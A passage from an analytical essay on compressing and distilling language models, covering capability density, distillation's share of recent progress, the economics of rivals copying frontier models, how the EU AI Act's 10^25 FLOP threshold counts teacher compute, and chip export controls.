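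Small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so Epoch AI expects the lag in ordinary use to be somewhat longer. The series ends in August 2025, and closed models have improved so much since then that the lag may have changed.

In AI Engineer (2026), the speaker Ahmad Osman forecasts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on one 32 GB card in roughly 18 months, by late 2027. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters and needs 375 GB at 4 bits, so the new model would have to match it in about a twelfth of the memory.

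### Ability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes a general trend for this kind of shrinking. It defines a model's capability density as its ability per parameter. Because there is no absolute scale of ability, the paper estimates how many parameters a reference model would need to perform as well on standard benchmarks, then divides that by the model's actual parameter count. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

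According to the law, the highest density doubles every few months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses a doubling time of 3.5 months, at which density grows nearly elevenfold in a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 750 billion parameters now would take about 70 billion in a year and 4 billion in a little over two years. Four billion is roughly the most that a flagship phone can run. Osman's twelvefold reduction would take just over a year, so his forecast is cautious by this standard.

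The law fails for factual knowledge, however. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on questions about facts. Accuracy rose by 14.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If density doubled every 3.5 months, a model of fixed size should therefore have gained

14.9 × log10(2) / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 points a month

or about 15 points a year. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. Density did rise on reasoning benchmarks over the same period. So a small model in 2026 may reason as well as a much larger one from 2024 and still know far fewer facts, as the limits on storage per parameter would suggest.

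### Cheaper models from the same developer

OpenAI says that its GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. Neither company appears to have disclosed how many parameters the models have, or whether it distilled the cheaper one from the more expensive one, so it is unclear whether these are cases of a frontier ability moving into a smaller model within months.

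A lower price is poor evidence of either, because price also depends on the chips, the profit margin, the number of tokens a model writes and the share of its parameters it uses for each token. AISI compared the cost of tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved. At advertised prices, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Yet V4-Pro isn't small: scaling01 describes Kimi K3 as almost twice its size, which implies that V4-Pro has roughly 1.5 trillion parameters.

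OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 versions of both Sol and Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi notes that in most of OpenAI's charts the new versions reach any given score at a much lower price than Anthropic's models. Those charts don't give any of the models' sizes either.

OpenAI's "mini" models are somewhat better evidence. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats them as distilled and infers from their speed that they could plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the originals. In Epoch AI's May ECI data, GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, scored 148.7, and GPT-5, released seven months earlier, scored 150.0. If the guess about size is right, OpenAI needed a little over seven months to get GPT-5's overall ability into a much smaller model.

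### Everything else that shrinks models

The small models in these series improved for many reasons. Developers found better data, designs and reinforcement learning methods, and they trained small models for longer. Training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI.

Estimates of algorithmic progress combine most of these improvements. Epoch AI separates the effect of better software from that of more training compute, and finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, but this reflects cheaper hardware and market forces as well as better algorithms. The investor Tunguz cites a study that found that the ability per watt of models run on local hardware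 rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. Better models accounted for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for 1.7.

None of these figures separates distillation from other software improvements. If a developer trains a small model on a teacher's answers, the improvement counts as better software. The student's recorded training compute usually leaves out the teacher's, so distillation can make software progress look faster than it was. Reasoning models can also gain ability by using more compute for each answer, which doesn't appear in the training figures.

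One might try to estimate distillation's contribution by taking out what software progress explains. Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, at 148.2 on the ECI, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, released the previous August. K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as much. At a sixfold improvement a year, software progress over the 5.7 months between the two releases would explain a factor of about 2.3, leaving a factor of about five.

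The evidence does not justify crediting all of that to distillation, even though Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot may also have had better methods than the average trend implies, copied OpenAI's methods, or aimed more directly at public benchmarks.

### The missing estimate

In May 2026, the policy researcher Miles Brundage said he had seen no good quantitative analysis of distillation's share. The closest is in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which concludes from patchy evidence that distillation might reduce the compute needed several-fold. DeepSeek distilled R1into Qwen2.5 models and produced students that performed as well as ordinary models trained with much more compute. The ordinary models had taken several times as much pretraining compute when the comparison was on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and orders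 of magnitude more when it was on the MATH competition problems. The difference between the two results is a good reason not to trust either as a general figure.

Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

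The benefit also depends on the size of the student, as the scores of R1 and its students show.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

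A 7-billion-parameter model largely keeps R1's performance on MATH, but the other two columns show large losses at that size. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

Comparing existing distilled and undistilled models won't produce an estimate either. The gaming-card series includes the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and QwQ-32B, which owes its reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning. They came out less than two months apart and scored 62 and 59 on GPQA, respectively, but their training differed in many ways besides distillation. Many distilled models also aren't labelled as such.

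Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the lag of Chinese models could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine. If it does, nobody will be able to tell from the lag alone whether the new defences against distillation or a shortage of chips caused it. American officials had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at around the same time as the defences were introduced, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed its releases because it had fewer chips.

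A controlled experiment could separate the causes, at least for one size of model. Researchers would pretrain two 8-billion-parameter models, one with the data and methods of 2024 and one with those of 2026, and remove as much AI-written text as they could from both datasets. They would then train one copy of each with a teacher's answers and another without, using the reinforcement learning methods of the same year. The copies without a teacher would get extra training compute equal to what the teacher used to write its answers. Private benchmarks would prevent anyone from training for the test. With made-up ECI scores, the results might look like this:

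| | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 methods | 120 | 127 |
| 2026 methods | 130 | 133 |

The total improvement is 13 points. The teacher adds 7 points with the old methods but only 3 with the new ones, perhaps because better reinforcement learning now teaches some of the same skills. Distillation's share is 54 percent if the teacher is added first and 23 percent if the new methods are added first, and the researchers would need to report both. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, the teacher's contribution would equal six months of progress with the old methods and less than three months with the new ones.

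The researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several sizes and with different teachers. Pretraining the two models on 15 trillion tokens each would take about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. A large laboratory could afford that much compute, but few universities could.

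## What does compression imply for the importance of large training runs?

Somebody has to train a large model before anyone can distil it, so compression doesn't make large training runs unnecessary. But it changes who benefits from them, and it makes training compute a worse guide to what a model can do. Some people conclude that large runs now matter more, because one large model can teach many small ones. Others think that large runs still produce new abilities but are less profitable, because rivals can copy the results cheaply. Others expect large pretraining runs to lose importance as developers find other ways to get the same abilities.

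### One teacher, many students

Compression arguably makes large runs more important because many students can share the cost of one teacher, and a better teacher gives each student a better start. NVIDIA's proposal to give a full training run only to the largest model in a family follows this reasoning, as did Meta's plan for Llama 4. Epoch AI and contributors to Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter write that Meta distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, also by Epoch AI, Meta later reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model. A developer can therefore recover part of a teacher's cost through its students even if it never releases the teacher.

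The first premise is sound for a company that makes several models, but the second has limits. Suppose a teacher costs $1 billion and adds $150 million to the value of each of ten students, or $1.5 billion in total. That teacher pays for itself. If the company spends another $1 billion on a better teacher that adds only $10 million more per student, it gets back $100 million. The capacity gap makes such a small return likely for very small students, which stopped improving in the experiments on web text when the teacher became much better than they were. Larger students usually gain more from a stronger teacher, at least in reasoning. The argument is therefore stronger for training one large teacher than for making each new teacher larger than the last.

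Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments and much less on final training runs. A company that wants a good teacher model has to pay for those experiments too, so its whole supply of chips matters more than any single run.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level on the same budget. In their model,

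p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, p. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a.

Improvements that make training cheaper can greatly widen access to a given ability. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. But the developers with the most money benefit from the same improvements, so they reach new levels of performance first and keep their lead while older abilities spread.

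Compression lets someone with a single graphics card run a model that matches the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It also helps large developers serve their own models more cheaply and use their chips more efficiently during training. For example, if a quantized copy of a model generates text twice as fast, its developer can collect twice as many attempts for reinforcement learning in the same time.

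Distilling a stronger model helps only developers that are behind, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10. If better algorithms make both six times as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute. If distillation then makes the follower another four times as efficient, the ratio falls to 2.5. Epoch AI doubts that distillation reduces the compute needed by as much as tenfold, so it would probably narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

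The leading developer can widen the gap again by spending more. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others, and may also keep some of their best algorithms secret. They expect followers to catch up mainly where performance has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can now improve them only slightly. Where models compete directly, as in trading, even a small advantage can be worth a great deal.

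They also expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest developers' models and spread later. The delay gives governments and companies a chance to prepare, for instance by using the best models to find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Distillation may shorten this delay. The British government estimates that, for hacking, the delay is now four to seven months for the best open-weight models.

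### When a large run stops paying

If a rival can copy a model soon after its release, the original developer has only a short time to earn back its costs. This concern is behind much of the 2026 dispute over distillation. How serious the concern is depends on how much the developer and the copier each spend, how long the developer's lead lasts, and how much revenue the developer earns in that time.

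In the following example, all the figures are invented.

- A developer spends $1 billion on a new model, including the experiments.
- While no rival has a comparable model, the developer earns $150 million a month after the cost of serving customers.
- A rival then copies the model for $100 million. Competition lowers prices, and each company earns $30 million a month.
- Eighteen months after the model's release, newer models have replaced both.

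If L is the lead in months, the developer's profit in millions of dollars is

150 × L + 30 × (18 − L) − 1,000

and the copier's is 30 × (18 − L) − 100.

| Lead | Developer's profit | Copier's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | −$220 million | $380 million |
| 4 months | $20 million | $320 million |
| 6 months | $260 million | $260 million |
| 9 months | $620 million | $170 million |
| 12 months | $980 million | $80 million |

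The large run is profitable only if its developer has a lead of at least about 3.8 months over the copier. With a six-month lead, the two companies make the same profit, but the copier risks a tenth as much money. If the next model costs twice as much and earns no more, its developer needs a lead of more than 12 months.

The result is even more sensitive to what happens after the copy appears. Customers may stay with the original developer out of habit or because they have built products around its model. If this kept its income at $60 million a month instead of $30 million, the run would pay for itself without any lead. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that network effects and economies of scale can protect a company after it loses its technical advantage. If competition instead removed all profit once the copy appeared, the developer would need a lead of 6.7 months. But the copier would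 then lose its own $100 million, so a company would make a copy only if it had another reason to, such as government support.

The copier's cost determines whether anyone copies at all. If better defences raised it from $100 million to $500 million, copying a model with a four-month lead would lose $80 million. A rival that foresaw this wouldn't copy the model, and the developer could earn $1.7 billion over the 18 months. The true cost is certainly higher than the price of the teacher's answers. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so access to other companies' models and published methods hasn't removed their need to pay for research.

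A developer can also delay copying by using its best model only internally for a while. In the example, a three-month delay in release would cost the developer $90 million, assuming that newer models still arrived on the same date and copying still took as long after release. The delay makes sense only if internal use is worth more than that, perhaps because the model speeds up research on the next one.

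The mechanism is real, but companies publish too little about costs and revenues to show how close they are to the break-even point. Their spending suggests that they don't expect to fall below it soon. In April 2026, Epoch AI described American data-centre construction as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. But companies can misjudge an investment, and they also need those data centres to serve customers.

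### Replacing the teacher

The simplest of several arguments that large pretraining runs matter less is based on diminishing returns. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) summarises research on "meek" models, which developers train with modest resources. Each additional dollar of compute improves a model by less than the last, so meek models should eventually approach the best ones.

This prediction is plausible for tasks where performance has a ceiling. For harder tasks it depends on the measure, because a small difference in cross-entropy can determine whether a model finishes a long task or fails. Open-weight models also haven't come closer to the best closed models on Epoch AI's broad index since 2023, but many of them are large and expensive, so they aren't a direct test of the prediction.

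Another version relies on reinforcement learning, which can add much ability with little compute. In its post on compute metrics, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and o1-high scored 77 percent. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and using the same amount for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little. Part of the gain came from letting the model write longer answers.

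But the same post says that reasoning training depends on a strong pretrained model, and R1-Zero also started from one. These results show that more pretraining was a poor use of additional compute for those models, but not that a developer could have skipped the pretraining the models already had.

The third version concerns inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests this rule of thumb:

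effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so using 10,000 times as much compute on each answer is an increase of four orders of magnitude. For a model pretrained with 10^24 FLOP, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8. The model would perform about as well as one pretrained with 10^26.8 FLOP, more than 600 times as much.

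Compression reduces the compute needed to substitute extra inference for pretraining. A student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters can generate about ten times as many tokens for the same compute. By the rule, that is worth about five times as much pretraining, which could make up for part of what the student lost in distillation. However, extra thinking helps most with maths, programming and other tasks where someone can check the answer. It can't recover an obscure fact that the student never stored. With many methods, more inference also eventually stops helping.

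Inference compute can even produce a teacher. Forethought describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go. The program combined a network that suggested moves with a search procedure that ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. Together they played better than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search chose, then repeated the process with the improved network. The teacher in each round was the same network with more inference compute, so DeepMind didn't need a larger one.

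If language models can improve in this way, developers will depend less on having a larger model to copy. They may still need very large training runs, because generating the teacher's answers also uses compute. Forethought distinguishes between using more inference after release, which would shift spending away from training, and using it to create training data, which could make large pretraining runs worthwhile again.

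Forethought was writing in February 2025, when reports suggested that pretraining might have stalled at about the scale of GPT-4. Developers have since built larger models, such as Kimi K3, which has about four times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of this argument, in which pretraining contributes a smaller share of a model's ability but the rest still depends on it.

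### A line at 10^25 FLOP

Governments that use training compute to decide which models to regulate have a more immediate problem. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

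Compute was a reasonable measure when the EU drafted the law. According to Epoch AI, pretraining then took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, and models trained with more compute were reliably more capable. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, and a regulator can check it afterwards.

Distillation weakens the connection because most of the compute behind a student may have been used to train its teacher, as in the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter student and a 400-billion-parameter teacher.

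| What the regulator counts | FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | No |
| The above, plus running the teacher on the student's text | 8.5 × 10^23 | No |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 3.7 × 10^25 | Yes |

A small student like this wouldn't match the best models, so the gap in the count may do little harm. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a more serious case because it came close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Its estimated training compute is 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half of the EU's limit. Epoch AI's estimates leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, but a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3 would have had to generate about 57 trillion tokens to bring the total above the limit. The highest estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax collected from Claude by February was 400 billion tokens.

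Distillation is only one way to keep a capable model below the limit. Microsoft pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP and without a teacher model from another company, though its reinforcement learning would add to the total. A developer can also have a smaller model generate longer reasoning at inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none imposes a duty tied to inference.

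### How the Commission counts the teacher

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule that developers should count all the compute that contributed to a model's abilities. If a developer trains on synthetic text that isn't public, it must count the compute used to generate that text, including any samples it discarded. It doesn't have to count the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation or a reward model.

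The second row of the table is therefore closest to the Commission's method, and in that row the student falls below the threshold by a factor of about 12. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

The exclusion matters less when a company distils its own model. The Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and that anything the same provider develops from that run is part of the same model. It lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model ends. A company's duties for the teacher may therefore also cover the student, regardless of how much compute the student itself used. It is less clear whether they do if the student had its own large pretraining run.

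This inheritance does not apply to a company that distils somebody else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that starts from an open base model takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the base model's training compute. For Qwen2.5-32B, that threshold is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote the 800,000 long solutions in the earlier example, generating them and training the Qwen model on them once would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/500 of the threshold.

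In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for a stricter count. Their main principle is that a developer should count everything it spent to make a model, including the training of a teacher model. Otherwise the developer could move most of a project's compute into activities the rules exempt.

DeepSeek-V3's reported cost of under $6 million left out only part of the cost of R1, which DeepSeek used as a teacher for V3. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's own base model, and the reported cost included that model's pretraining. It did not include R1's later training or the experiments behind the two models.

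Casper and colleagues would exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets for free. Anyone can use these, and nobody may know how much compute went into them. To stop a company from releasing half of a project and then claiming the exemption, they suggest counting anything the same company released in the previous six months or so. The Commission's guidelines appear more vulnerable to this tactic because they exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, so a company could publish its teacher model's answers and then train a student model on them.

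Neither approach works well when the model being copied is closed and belongs to a rival. Casper and colleagues would have the copier count the compute it directly incurs, including an estimate for its queries but apparently not the rival's training run. The separate cost threshold they propose might help a little, since a bill for queries is easy to audit. But queries are cheap, so a copier could stay below that threshold too.

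### Harmless small models

A rule that counted all of the teacher's compute would cover many models that pose little danger. Suppose a company distils the 400-billion-parameter teacher into an 8-billion-parameter model that summarises email and answers simple questions. With the teacher's training included, the small model's total is above 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, even though it can do far less than an undistilled model with the same total. If the company makes 20 such models, all 20 exceed the rule's threshold because of the same training run.

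Dividing the teacher's compute among its students wouldn't solve the problem. With 20 students, each share would be 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and every student might fall below the threshold, including the most capable. A company could also make extra students just to reduce each share.

European law has some safeguards against covering too many models. The limit applies only to general-purpose models, and the European Commission normally expects such a model to have used more than 10^23 FLOP in its own training. A small student that only transcribes speech or corrects spelling would fall outside the rules however large its teacher was. The provider of a general-purpose model above the limit can also argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

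Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impractical to impose the same duties on several nearly identical models. They mention regulating the developer or the family of models instead, but leave the details open. Epoch AI also suggests regulating at the level of the organisation, and proposes combining compute with direct tests of ability. For example, a regulator could count the teacher's compute when deciding which models to test, and impose the full duties only on those that do well. The maker of a harmless model would then have to go through only one round of testing. This would work only if the tests covered the dangerous abilities, since a distilled model can lose one skill and keep another.

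Under Article 51, the Commission can already designate a model below the compute threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. But the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level will rise over time. A distilled model that matches last year's best models may never be among the most advanced, even if it has a dangerous skill that those models had. A fixed test for that skill would identify it regardless of how far other models had advanced.

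The Commission can also change the compute threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated law of 27 July. Raising it would exempt some ordinary models but miss more distilled ones, so no single threshold can solve both problems.

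Any method of counting also depends on honest reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators rely on developers' own figures, and that none can independently check whether a company has used distillation to stay below a threshold.

### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep Chinese labs from training models as good as American ones. Both supporters and critics of this policy can cite distillation to support their position.

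Critics can say that distillation lets a laboratory obtain the results of a large training run without the chips. If the student is small, its users don't need restricted chips either. Chinese laboratories have also done well with limited hardware. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million. A shortage of chips can even give a laboratory more reason to try risky ideas that might save compute.

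Supporters of chip export controls can reply that a laboratory with a good teacher model still needs chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Distillation may help a laboratory catch up but not get ahead. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. It quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, as saying that the gap may be "actually widening".

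The dispute also depends on what kind of algorithmic progress matters most. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) distinguishes innovations that help at any scale from those that help much more with large amounts of compute. Controls do little to stop the first kind. The second kind favours whoever has the most chips. Epoch AI gives the example of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It makes training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale. Some innovations of this kind bring little benefit in small experiments or even make results worse, so a laboratory without enough chips might test a valuable idea and wrongly reject it. It can still copy the idea once someone else has published it.

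In the example of the leader and the follower, distillation reduced a tenfold difference in compute to an effective gap of 2.5. If the controls widen the difference to a factor of 30, the effective gap becomes 7.5. The controls still hold the follower back, although distillation cancels part of their effect. Cutting off access to the teacher would restore the full gap of 30.

This arithmetic applies to the race for the best model, but chip controls are much less useful for keeping a particular ability out of reach, because the compute needed to reproduce it falls every year and a good open-weight model can spread it at once. Controls on exporting models would face the same problem as the European threshold if they relied on training compute. As Casper and colleagues note, a 2025 American framework set its limit for model weights at 10^26 FLOP. If the teacher's training compute didn't count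 toward the student's total, a company could train a teacher above that limit, keep it in the country, and export a student distilled from it.

A shift towards inference could make chips more important again. If a model needs long chains of reasoning to perform well, a laboratory with the weights but few chips can't run many copies of it, as Forethought points out in discussing stolen and open-weight models. But a laboratory can spread inference over many smaller data centres instead of using one enormous one, which would make its use of restricted chips harder for a government to monitor.
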